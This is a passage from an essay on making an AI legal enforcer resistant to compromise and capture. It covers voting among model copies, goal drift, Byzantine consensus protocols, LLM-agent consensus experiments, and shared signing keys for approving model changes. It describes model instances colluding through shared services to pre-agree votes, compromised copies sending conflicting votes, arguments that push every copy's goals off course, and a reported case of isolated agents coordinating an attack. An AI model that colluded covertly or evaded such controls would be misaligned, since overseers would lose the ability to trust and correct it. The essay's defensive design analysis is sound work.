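Diversity has another drawback for an enforcer. The state wants to preserve a single set of goals, but models that differ enough to make different mistakes may also have learned different goals from the same charter. The measurements above use questions with known answers, so they don't show how far the models' goals diverge. If the goals differ, the vote preserves a compromise among them that nobody examined or approved, and replacing one model could change that compromise.

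The compromise may not even be coherent. Suppose the charter counts something as a private army if it consists of weapons and a private company commands it. Three models consider the fleet of repair drones:

| | Are the drones weapons? | Does the company command them? | Is the fleet a private army? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
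| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model reasons consistently, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox and know it from courts with several judges. If the models voted only on the final ruling, the state would have no agreed reasons to apply to the next case. If they vote on each question separately, the result can be a ruling that most of them reject.

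A design closer to the Shuttle's avoids the compromise. Copies of the approved model would make every ruling, and a different model would only compare its own answer with theirs. If the answers differed, the state would hold the ruling for people to decide. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that used this principle. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two separately written programs and disconnected them if their outputs diverged. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs' outputs differed.

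An enforcer has no fallback as safe as a red signal, because delaying a ruling during an attempted coup may decide the outcome. The second model would also have to disagree with the first only rarely. If it differed on one ruling in 100, people would have to decide 10,000 cases a day, so the state would probably have to limit the check to major rulings. The check would still miss errors the two models share.

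When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the state can require more than a simple majority. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold according to how harmful each mistake is, instead of always using a majority, reduced the expected loss by about 13 per cent. Accounting for correlation as well brought the reduction to about 16 per cent. For a request to deploy troops in the capital, the state might require all three instances to approve. Shared errors make this rule much weaker. If each instance wrongly approves 1 per cent of such requests and their errors are independent, all three would wrongly approve the same request once in a million times. If 10 per cent of those errors are shared, it would happen once in a thousand.

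### Random and systematic drift

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests using voting to correct goal drift as well as mistakes. Many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds would judge a question separately, and the institution would follow the majority. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that this would remove "effectively random" drift, which affects different systems at different times or in different directions.

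Even when drift is random, voting alone is not enough if the drift accumulates. An instance that keeps notes on its past cases might, for example, have a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently adopting a narrower idea of what an army is. After ten years, about 10 per cent of such instances would have drifted, and a majority vote of 99 would almost never be wrong. After 50 years, about 40 per cent would have drifted, and the vote would be wrong 2 per cent of the time. It would be no better than a coin toss after 69 years and wrong 97 per cent of the time after 90. As with stored bits, the state has to repair the drifted instances while they are still a minority, for example by replacing them with fresh copies of the approved model.

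Systematic drift happens when something pushes every instance the same way. For example, the drone company's lawyers might find an argument that persuades the model, and file it at all five sites. All hundred instances could then adopt the narrower idea of an army within a week, and a vote among them would confirm it. Using different models might not prevent this. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, the transcript of one weak model caused models from two other companies to drift from their goal.

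To notice systematic drift, the state needs to compare its copies with something the cause of the drift hasn't affected, such as a copy with no case history or, as a later section discusses, judges briefed in different ways. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list warning signs, including an AI system endorsing an option that less-informed versions of itself strongly reject. They think the institution could usually find the reason and modify the design. If not, a cautious institution could keep its systems away from the inputs that cause the problem. The charter enforcer can't easily do that, because it has to rule on the arguments people bring to it.

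Voting also assumes that the voters reach their answers separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate in July 2026, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If instances of the enforcer could exchange messages, they might agree on a ruling before voting, and the count would look the same as honest agreement. The state would therefore have to check every service the instances share, including logs, databases and software stores, for ways to pass messages. It would also need a voting procedure that still works when some voters lie.

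## Reaching agreement when some copies are compromised

A majority vote works only if each voter sends the same vote to everyone. Suppose three instances of the charter enforcer exchange rulings on whether the army may enter the capital. Instance A finds the order lawful and B finds it unlawful. An attacker who controls C makes it send "lawful" to A and "unlawful" to B. Each honest instance counts two votes to one for its own view, so one site permits the troops to move while another orders the police to stop them. The state could have a single machine collect all the votes, but whoever controlled that machine would control every ruling.

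Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a component may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to different components. With the right protocol, the hundred instances could agree on one ruling even if an attacker controlled 33 of them. But the ruling could still be wrong, and a weakness shared by every copy could let the attacker take control of all hundred at once.

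### Why three members are not enough

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Generals camped around an enemy city communicate by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who then compare what they received. A solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
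2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

In the charter state, each instance would take a turn as commander and announce its ruling. If both conditions held for every announcement, all honest instances would end up with the same list of rulings and count the same majority.

Three generals cannot meet these conditions if one of them may be a traitor and the messages are unsigned. Imagine that Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. This could have happened in two ways:

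- The commander is loyal and ordered both to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying. By the second condition, Lieutenant 1 must attack.
- The commander is the traitor. He sent "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who reported his order truthfully.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages whether the commander is loyal or the traitor, so any rule he follows must have him do the same thing in both cases. He has to attack if the commander is loyal, so he also attacks if the commander is the traitor. When the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 receives an order to retreat, and Lieutenant 1 reports an order to attack. Lieutenant 2 would receive the same messages if a loyal commander had ordered a retreat and Lieutenant 1 were lying. He would have to retreat then, so he retreats here too. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, which breaks the first condition. Further rounds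 of messages do not help if the traitor lies consistently.

The impossibility for three generals extends to larger groups. If some method let 3f generals agree despite f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, which the method can handle, so the three would reach agreement, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to survive f Byzantine faults without signed messages. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of such informal arguments and refer them to an earlier paper for a rigorous proof.

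Four generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each obeys the majority of his three reports. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same decision.

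With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to relay what others relayed to them, and the number of messages grows very rapidly. For 100 members, 33 of them traitors, one announcement would take more than 10⁶³ messages.

### Signatures, delays and quorums

If nobody can forge a signature, two lieutenants who compare a traitor's conflicting signed orders have proof that he contradicted himself, and both can fall back on the same default. Lamport and colleagues show that signed messages allow agreement with any number of traitors. The enforcer's instances could sign their messages with keys that attestation ties to the approved model. But Lamport's result assumes that every honest message arrives and that a general can tell when one is missing. On a real network, an attacker can hold messages back, and an instance that has received nothing from a partner cannot tell whether the partner has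 failed or is only slow.

Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999) describes a protocol for such networks. It needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, even with signatures. Since f members may never answer, a group of n has to be able to act on n − f answers. The silent members may be honest but slow, so f of the answers received may come from faulty members. The other n − 2f answers, which are honest, have to outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

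The protocol makes each decision by quorum, the number of members whose agreement it needs. With 3f + 1 members, the quorum is 2f + 1. The number of members that any two quorums share is at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1.

Suppose a group has 3f + 1 copies, at most f of them are faulty, and a decision needs a quorum of 2f + 1 endorsements. Any two quorums share at least f + 1 copies, so at least one shared copy is honest. An honest copy never endorses two contradictory decisions, so they cannot both get a quorum. Faulty copies cannot block a quorum by staying silent, because the 2f + 1 honest copies are enough to form one.

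### How the protocol works with four replicas

The protocol keeps several copies of a service, called replicas, in the same state by having them process the same requests in the same sequence. The sequence matters to the enforcer. For example, if parliament dismisses the army's commander on the morning he orders troops into the capital, whether his order is lawful may depend on which was filed first.

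With four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, one may be faulty and a quorum is three. One replica is the leader and the others are its backups. A filing goes through five steps:

1. **Request.** A court sends the filing to the replicas.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The leader gives the filing the next number in the queue, say 500, and sends the number and the filing's hash to the backups.
3. **Prepare.** Each backup checks that the leader has not already sent it a different filing as number 500, then sends its acceptance to all the others. Once a replica holds matching messages from three replicas, including the leader and itself, no other filing can get number 500 under this leader.
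4. **Commit.** That replica sends a commit message to the others. When it holds matching commit messages from three replicas, including itself, it rules on the filing, after first dealing with every lower number.
5. **Reply.** Each replica sends its ruling to the court, which accepts a ruling once two replicas have sent the same one. At least one of the two is honest.

Now suppose an attacker controls replica 0, the leader. Replica 0 sends the dismissal to replica 1 as number 500, and the troop order to replicas 2 and 3 under the same number. Only replicas 0 and 1 can support the dismissal, which is one short of a quorum. Replicas 0, 2 and 3 can support the troop order, which is enough for a quorum, so at most one filing becomes number 500. If the leader sent a different filing to each backup, none would reach a quorum and the replicas would have to change leader.

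A backup starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the backup has dealt with the request, the backup stops accepting the leader's messages and calls for replica 1 to become the next leader. The call includes a record of the filings that reached a quorum in the prepare step. The new leader must have these records from three replicas before it can start.

The commit step protects earlier decisions during this change of leader. If any honest replica has ruled on number 500, it received commit messages from three replicas, at least two of them honest. Any three records include one from those two, so the new leader has to keep the same filing as number 500. The backups repeat the new leader's calculation and reject the result if it is wrong. One faulty replica cannot force out a good leader, because at least two replicas have to call for the change.

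### A hundred instances at five sites

The enforcer's hundred instances can reach agreement with up to 33 of them faulty, using a quorum of 67. Any two quorums share at least 34 members, one more than the attacker may control. A police commander who receives a ruling should wait for 34 matching replies before acting on it.

The instances at one site share a building and staff, so an attacker who takes over a site would probably control all 20. The group can survive that, but two sites hold 40 instances, which exceeds the limit. If both were compromised, the attacker could help form two contradictory quorums. If both were disconnected, the remaining 60 instances would be too few to rule on anything. Spreading the hundred instances across seven sites, with 14 or 15 at each, would let the state lose any two.

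The main drawback is the extra computation. Castro and Liskov built a file system on their protocol that ran only 3 per cent slower than an ordinary one, but a ruling takes far more computation than reading a file. If all hundred instances ruled on every case, the enforcer could issue 10,000 rulings a day instead of a million. Assigning each case to four instances at random would take less computation. But if 33 of the hundred were compromised, about 40 per cent of such groups would contain at least two compromised instances, and a group of four can tolerate only one.

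The state could instead have all hundred members agree on the order and content of the filings but rule jointly only on the major ones. Agreeing on a filing takes about 20,000 short messages, and one round of messages can cover many filings.

### When messages are late

In 1985, Michael Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one member may stop working and the network is fully asynchronous, meaning there is no limit on how long messages take. Roughly, this is because the others can never be sure whether to wait for a silent member or go on without it.

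Castro and Liskov's protocol avoids this result by relying on timing only to guarantee an eventual answer. Honest replicas never commit to contradictory decisions, however late messages arrive. The protocol guarantees an answer as long as delays do not keep growing faster than the replicas' timeouts, which double each time a new leader fails. An attacker who floods the network can therefore stop the enforcer from ruling, but cannot make it issue contradictory rulings. During a coup, stopping it might be all the attacker needs, so the charter would have to specify what the police should do when no ruling arrives.

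The doubling also lets an attacker stall the group. Leadership passes around the group in a fixed order, so an attacker would try to compromise 33 consecutive instances. If the first timeout were one second, the group would then wait about 136 years for an honest leader. The state would have to cap the timeouts or choose leaders in an order that the attacker could not predict.

### Matching inputs and changing members

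The protocol also requires replicas to be deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always gives the same result. The enforcer would need the exact arithmetic discussed earlier, or the court would have to compare only decisions, not their wording.

Some inputs, such as the time, also differ between machines. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the leader proposes a value and the replicas agree on it together with the request. They need a fixed rule for rejecting a bad value. Alternatively, the leader collects proposals from 2f + 1 replicas and every replica uses the median. For the enforcer, at most 33 of the 67 proposals could be faulty, so the median would always lie within the range of the honest ones. Random seeds need a stricter rule, because a compromised leader could try thousands of seeds and keep one that produced the ruling the attacker wanted.

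Over a century, the state will also replace every machine several times, and quorums are certain to overlap only if all members use the same membership list. Suppose the state replaces 40 instances at once and some of the others are slow to receive the new list. The 40 retired instances and 27 of the remaining ones could form a quorum under the old list, while the 40 new instances and a different 27 of the remaining ones form one under the new list. The two quorums would have no member in common.

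The usual remedy is to make each change of membership a numbered decision. A quorum of the old members agrees that, from a certain decision number on, only votes from the new list of members count. Retired instances should also destroy their signing keys, since anyone who collected 67 of these keys could sign a false history in which the change never happened.

### Restarting replicas before they fail

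In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), Castro and Liskov point out that the basic protocol allows at most f faults over the whole life of the system. A system that runs for many years is likely to exceed this limit. A compromised replica may also behave normally until the attacker controls enough others, so waiting for signs of trouble is unsafe. They therefore restart every replica at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects it is compromised.

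A hardware timer interrupts the replica and hands control to a small program in read-only memory. The program saves the replica's records and checks the replica's code against a stored hash. If the code is corrupt, the program fetches a correct copy from the other replicas. The program then reboots the machine. The replica changes the keys that protect messages sent to it, because an attacker may have copied the old ones. It also compares its records with those of the other replicas and replaces any that are wrong. No more than f replicas recover at a time, so the service can continue.

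With these restarts, the system can survive any number of faults over its life, as long as no more than f replicas fail within a period called the window of vulnerability. Its length is

T_v = 2T_k + T_r,

where T_k is the longest time between key changes and T_r is the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery. Castro and Liskov say that the window can be as short as a few minutes under normal conditions. If an attacker compromised one of the enforcer's instances a day, he would control 34 within five weeks without restarts. If every instance restarted daily, he would rarely control more than one or two at a time.

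Restarting does not remove a weakness in the approved code or model, so an attacker can use the same method again. It also preserves the records the group has agreed on. If the drone company's lawyers persuaded 67 instances to adopt a narrow definition of an army, that precedent would be part of the correct state, and every restarted instance would load it. The automatic restart also assumes that attackers lack physical access to the machines, but the charter state's own government has that access.

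### Agreement on a wrong ruling

Consensus protocols ensure that honest members agree, but those members can still agree on a bad decision. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution guarantees only that all processors use the same ones. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for checking the actions of AI systems that manage computer infrastructure, describes a valid leader proposing a correctly written command that deletes the only usable backup. The protocol can copy the command faithfully to every replica, so the design adds a separate safety check before execution.

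Tolerating up to f faults also gives little protection if the faults have a common cause. Castro and Liskov warn of this, and in their 1999 paper they recommend giving each replica different software, a different administrator and a different password. The enforcer's instances could differ in all these ways and still share one set of weights. A filing that manipulates one instance into favouring the drone company would probably work on most of the others. All hundred instances could then become faulty at once, and a quorum of 67 would approve the ruling.

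### Consensus among language-model agents

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose that several AI modules decide each critical action by Byzantine consensus. They recommend modules with different designs and training data, ideally from different vendors. They report no experiments, and they acknowledge that modules sharing a flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. Their example of five modules, one of them possibly faulty, also contains a mistake. They suggest that an action could go ahead after three or four modules approve it, but three are too few, because two groups of three may have only the faulty module in common.

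*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether language models can reach agreement by talking to one another. Groups of 4 to 16 agents tried to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number, and none had a reason to prefer any particular result. Of 600 runs without attackers, only 41.6 per cent ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4 per cent of runs when its prompt did not mention attackers, and in 59.1 per cent when the prompt warned that some might be present.

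Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones, and even one sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were stalemates, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid result. But the malicious agents had to send the same message to everyone, so the experiment did not test what makes Byzantine faults so difficult, which is that a faulty agent can send different messages to different agents.

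Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running a small Llama model and found that they often failed to agree even when attackers made up less than a third of the group. The researchers then added an ordinary program that discarded the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, which raised the success rate to nearly 100 per cent. In one test with four attackers, the agents agreed in all ten trials with the program and in two of ten without it.

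The attackers in this test proposed extreme values, not knowing that the program would discard them. Anand and Pappas say that a cleverer attacker could propose values inside the honest range. The method also requires sorting proposals from low to high, which is impossible with legal arguments. Both experiments used small models, and larger ones may do better. Even so, it would be safer for the charter state to run the protocol in conventional software and use the model only to decide cases.

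Some designs use the models' own judgement of which answers to trust. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) gives more weight to answers that a probe rates as more confident, and reports good results with six out of seven agents faulty. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent evaluates its neighbours' answers, filters out the unreliable ones and revises its own. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) uses no leader, because several malicious leaders in a row would force slow models to repeat their work. Instead, some agents write answers at the same time, while others score them independently.

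The one-third limit applies to the worst possible attacker, so success with six faulty agents out of seven does not refute it. Such success may be possible when the attackers are weaker, or when honest agents can recognise a wrong answer for themselves. The filtering method, for example, is meant for tasks with objectively verifiable answers. The enforcer would have no such answer to check against when it ruled on the repair drones.

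*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lowers the requirement to 2f + 1 agents by assuming that a model's errors are not malicious. That assumption is reasonable for office automation but would be unsafe for an enforcer that people have strong reasons to attack. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that methods for combining models' answers usually assume a trusted coordinator or well-behaved participants, so they are not consensus in the engineering sense.

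## Deciding who can change the system: shared keys and multi-party approval

An attacker who controls 33 of the enforcer's instances cannot force through a ruling, but an official who can load new weights onto all hundred machines can change how every instance rules. The state therefore has to decide who can change the weights, the system prompt or the surrounding software, and how many people must approve a change. Cryptography can strictly enforce a rule such as "any five of these nine people must approve", but it cannot stop the nine from losing their keys or falling under one person's control.

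### What a second person prevents

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together to carry out a dangerous action, and each should understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the control centres for American Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their launch keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

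The two-person rule stops a lone saboteur and catches many honest mistakes. It does not stop two people who conspire, or who both obey the same superior. It also becomes weaker as more people are eligible to be one of the two. Suppose each authorised official independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt. Among 20 officials, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 18 per cent, and the chance that at least two are is 1.7 per cent. Among five officials, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 0.1 per cent.

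The rule has to cover everything that can change the enforcer's rulings, including the program that checks approvals. In May 2025, two months before the "MechaHitler" posts, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process, and it promised extra checks. The July posts followed one of xAI's own updates, so any review the company did failed to catch that problem.

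### Splitting a secret among five people

The machines at the five sites can enforce an approval rule by rejecting any update that lacks a valid signature. An official who holds the whole private signing key can change the enforcer without anyone else's approval. If the state cuts the key into five pieces, losing any one piece makes the key useless, and each piece reveals part of it.

Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. Like the Reed–Solomon codes that protect the stored weights, it relies on the fact that k points determine a polynomial of degree below k, while k − 1 points do not. The following example splits a secret among five holders so that any three can recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Real schemes replace 17 with a prime of about 77 digits.

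1. The secret is 5. A dealer picks two random numbers, 7 and 4, and forms the polynomial f(x) = 5 + 7x + 4x², whose value at zero is the secret.
2. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 16, holder 2 receives f(2) = 1, and holders 3, 4 and 5 receive 11, 12 and 4.
3. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret with a standard formula for polynomials of this degree, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). This gives 48 − 3 + 11 = 56, which leaves a remainder of 5.

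Any other three holders get the same answer with different multipliers. Two holders together learn nothing about the secret. For example, holders 1 and 2 can work out only that the secret is 11 plus holder 3's share, modulo 17. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. This protection does not depend on how fast anyone's computer is, so it would last the century even if someone broke the signature method.

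### Signing without assembling the key

With Shamir's method, the dealer could still copy the whole key before splitting it, and whoever controls the computer that recombines the shares could copy it then. A threshold signature removes the second risk because the holders produce a signature together without ever assembling the key.

Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, show how this works. They use a number g and a kind of arithmetic in which anyone can compute gˢ from s but nobody has a practical way to get back from gˢ to s. The private key is s and the public key is Y = gˢ. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, computes R = gʳ and the hash c of R, Y and m, then publishes R and

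z = r + cs.

Anyone can check that gᶻ equals R × Yᶜ. The formula for z only multiplies s by a known number and adds another number, so each holder can compute a piece of z from their share. The table continues the example, with c = 6.

| Holder | Share | Multiplier | Random number | Piece of the signature (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 6 × 3 × 16 = 290, or 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 9 | 9 − 6 × 3 × 1 = −9, or 8 |
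| 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 4 + 6 × 1 × 11 = 70, or 2 |

The pieces add up to 11. Someone with the whole key would get the same result, since the random numbers add up to 15 and 15 + 6 × 5 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 11. Each holder's random number hides the share behind it, so the holders can publish their pieces safely. Practical schemes also stop a dishonest holder from choosing a random number after seeing the others'. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for one such scheme, FROST, in 2024.

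Distributed key generation removes the dealer as well. Each holder picks a random polynomial, computes its value at every holder's number, and gives each value to the matching holder. Each holder then adds up the values they have been given, and the total is their share of the private key. The private key is the sum of the polynomials' constant terms, and nobody has ever known that sum. Holders also publish g raised to the power of each of their coefficients, which lets recipients detect a false share and lets anyone compute the public key.

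A simpler alternative is to give each holder an ordinary key and have the machines count valid signatures. This works with any signature method, including quantum-resistant ones, whose keys are much harder to split into shares. It also shows outsiders who approved a change, whereas a threshold signature looks the same whether three people made it or one person secretly had the whole key. But every machine needs an updated list of keys whenever a holder changes. For the charter state, whose neighbours will want to know who signed, separate signatures are probably worth the trouble.

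### Changing the holders

Holders of a shared key can renew their shares without changing the key. They add a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero, with each holder contributing part of it. If the total in the example is 3x + x², the five shares become 3, 11, 12, 6 and 10, and the formula still gives 5. A thief who stole the first two shares before the change and the third after it would get 48 − 3 + 12 = 57, which leaves 6, the wrong secret. A similar method transfers shares to new people or raises the threshold.

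Issuing new shares of the same key works only if the holders delete their old ones, and no holder can prove they have done so. Three retired officials who had each kept an old share could still sign an update in the fiftieth year. The state can prevent this by replacing the key, but then it has to get the new public key to every machine and every inspector.

### Takeover and lock-out

Suppose five people hold shares, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing theirs. A 3-of-5 scheme becomes unusable if three or more are lost, which has a probability of

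10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵,

or about 0.9 per cent. A 5-of-5 scheme becomes unusable if anyone loses a share, and the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If a thief instead has a 10 per cent chance of stealing each share, the same figures apply in reverse order.

| Shares needed | Chance that the holders cannot sign | Chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
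| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

More holders can reduce both risks, and a 5-of-9 scheme brings each down to about 0.09 per cent. Regular checks matter even more. If the 10 per cent risk applies to each decade and nobody replaces lost shares, a 3-of-5 key has a 77 per cent chance of being unusable by the end of the century. If officials check every year and replace missing shares, the key becomes unusable only if three holders lose their shares in the same year, and the chance of that happening over the century is about 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that shares go missing independently, which would not be true if the holders kept them in the same building.

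The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held its 2025 election on Helios, a system that encrypts votes. Each of the three election committee members (IACR, 2025) held part of the decryption key, and counting the votes required all three parts. According to the association's statement, quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, this was to stop any two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes. But one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could count the votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, these professional cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

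The association announced a rerun with a 2-of-3 threshold, clearer written procedures and a replacement for Yung, who had resigned, Turner reported for the news site DIGIT. If each share has a 10 per cent chance of being lost and a 10 per cent chance of being stolen, the new threshold cuts the chance of lock-out from 27 per cent to 2.8 per cent and raises the chance of theft from 0.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent. The IACR's members could vote again, but an enforcer's founders might be dead by the time anyone discovered that the key was unusable.

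### The internet's root key

The longest public trial of shared control over an important key comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Since 2010, its operators have signed the top level of the system, the root zone, so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures trace back to one key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages that key through its IANA service.

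IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate the devices that contain the root zone's key signing key. Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and recovery requires five of them. None of these people may have ties to ICANN, to its subsidiary PTI, which operates the signing key, or to Verisign, which runs part of the root zone. The recovery holders must prove every year that they still have their shares. The devices never connect to a network and can destroy the signing key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by a participant in the key ceremonies.

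About four times a year, officers meet at one of two sites in the United States to sign the next three months' working keys, and anyone can watch online. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* explains that more than three officers are called to each ceremony in case of travel problems. Two designated people must act together to open the room that contains the safes, according to slides published by RIPE (2020).

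This arrangement is weaker than a threshold signature because each device holds the whole key and checks for three smart cards. The cards stay at the site in safety deposit boxes, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says the officers bring the box keys to ceremonies. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which is published in the policy. So if ICANN's staff chose to break into the boxes, only physical barriers, guards and publicity would protect the cards.

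In 2020 ICANN had to consider doing this. In February, the lock on a safe failed the day before a ceremony, and workers needed about 20 hours over two days to drill it open (Davies, 2020, *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*). Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Without another ceremony, the root's signatures would have stopped validating from July (Domain Incite, 2020). The operator considered drilling open three officers' boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement.

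Four officers eventually agreed to hand over their credentials, each to a different ICANN staff member, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The officers watched remotely, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures so that nobody would have to meet again that year. ICANN handled the emergency openly and with consent. But for one ceremony its own staff held more than the three credentials they needed, so the outside officers could not physically have stopped them. An emergency might also give a ruler who wanted to control the enforcer a good reason to ask for the shares.

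Replacing the root key takes longer than holding a ceremony. Wessels and Arends (2026) explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the operators meant to replace the key every three years. The operators postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because signals from some computers suggested that they did not yet have the new key. They generated another key in 2023, then retired it unused because the devices protecting it had reached the end of their support. They generated its successor in 2024 and first published it in the root zone in January 2025.

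The change took place on 11 October 2026, as ICANN (2026) had scheduled. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN reported on 15 October that the change had finished as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. It plans to revoke the old key, which had been in service for eight years, on 11 January 2027. The schedule in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the next key, along with six new devices, for April 2027.

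Another protection in the DNS software could also work for the charter state. When a new root key appears, signed by the old one, most of the computers that check signatures wait 30 days before trusting it. If they receive a validly signed list of keys without the new one during that time, the wait starts again. So if a thief uses a stolen key to sign a replacement, the rightful holders have a month to intervene.

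### Approval inside AI companies

AI developers have mainly considered shared control as a defence against theft. In 2024, the American research organisation RAND advised companies to protect the weights of advanced models by keeping all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and preparing for attacks by their own staff. The calculation about corrupt officials shows why the number of people with access matters even when two of them have to act together.

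OpenAI said in 2024 that access to storage containing its research models' weights required approval from several people. In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. But Anthropic's policy did not then require those protections to withstand sophisticated insiders, whom the company defined as people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The charter state would worry most about insiders of this kind.

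Outsiders can verify little of this. Auditors can inspect a company's access settings and interview its staff, but the public usually sees only a summary of their findings. A company can also rewrite its internal rules without outside approval. Even two diligent approvers usually answer to the same chief executive, who might be trying to plant a secret loyalty in the system.

Attestation could make such a rule easier to check. A program inside protected hardware could require the necessary signatures before releasing the weights or accepting new ones. Outsiders would still need evidence that the signing keys belonged to different people who could refuse. The root key's officers provide that evidence by attending in person.

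### Destroying the change key

The founders could go further and destroy the key that authorises changes, so that no later government could use it. They would have to convince everyone that no copy survived. If any three of five shares could reconstruct the key, it would be enough for three holders to honestly delete theirs, because the other two shares reveal nothing. If all five shares were needed, one honest holder would be enough. This makes 5-of-5 the best choice for a key that the state intends to destroy. It is the worst choice for a key that the state intends to keep, because losing any one share would make the key unusable.

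The cryptocurrency Zcash used a similar procedure in 2016. Six people jointly generated the secret numbers behind its cryptographic proofs and then destroyed their parts, so that nobody could use those numbers to counterfeit coins unless all six cheated. In 2018 a cryptographer working on the project found a separate flaw in the published mathematics that would have allowed counterfeiting anyway. The developers were able to remove it in an upgrade later that year because they had kept the ability to change the software.

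The charter state would face this problem many times over. Without a change key, it could not remove a hidden loyalty, renew the signatures on the approved model or approve software for new chips. If a fault needing repair had a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year, the chance of at least one during the term would be 63 per cent.

If the founders destroyed only the key for the weights and kept a maintenance key for hardware and signatures, the weights could still be changed, because whoever can approve new software around the model can also replace the program that checks the weights. Destroying every key, however, would limit the enforcer to its first software and to chips that could run it.

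Destroying the key also blocks only one way to change the system. A government that controls the buildings could still switch off the machines, install a different enforcer with a new key and order the police to obey it, though this would work only if the police complied.

A high threshold combined with a long public delay is a more practical compromise. The state might require seven of nine holders to approve new weights, publish the change at once and let it take effect a year later. Conspirators who had stolen seven shares could not use them during a coup. But a dangerous fault would also last a year, so a smaller group would need the power to suspend the enforcer temporarily. Conspirators could use that power too, and suspending the enforcer on the right day might be enough for their coup to succeed.

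### Holders whom one ruler appoints

The calculations so far assume that the holders are independent, but over a century all of them will be replaced several times. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who has held a role for the root key. Of the 21 officers and recovery holders who started in 2010, 17 had left by the end of 2025. IANA invites applications and bars people directly affiliated with the operators. The current 21 come from 17 countries, and no single government appoints them or could arrest most of them.

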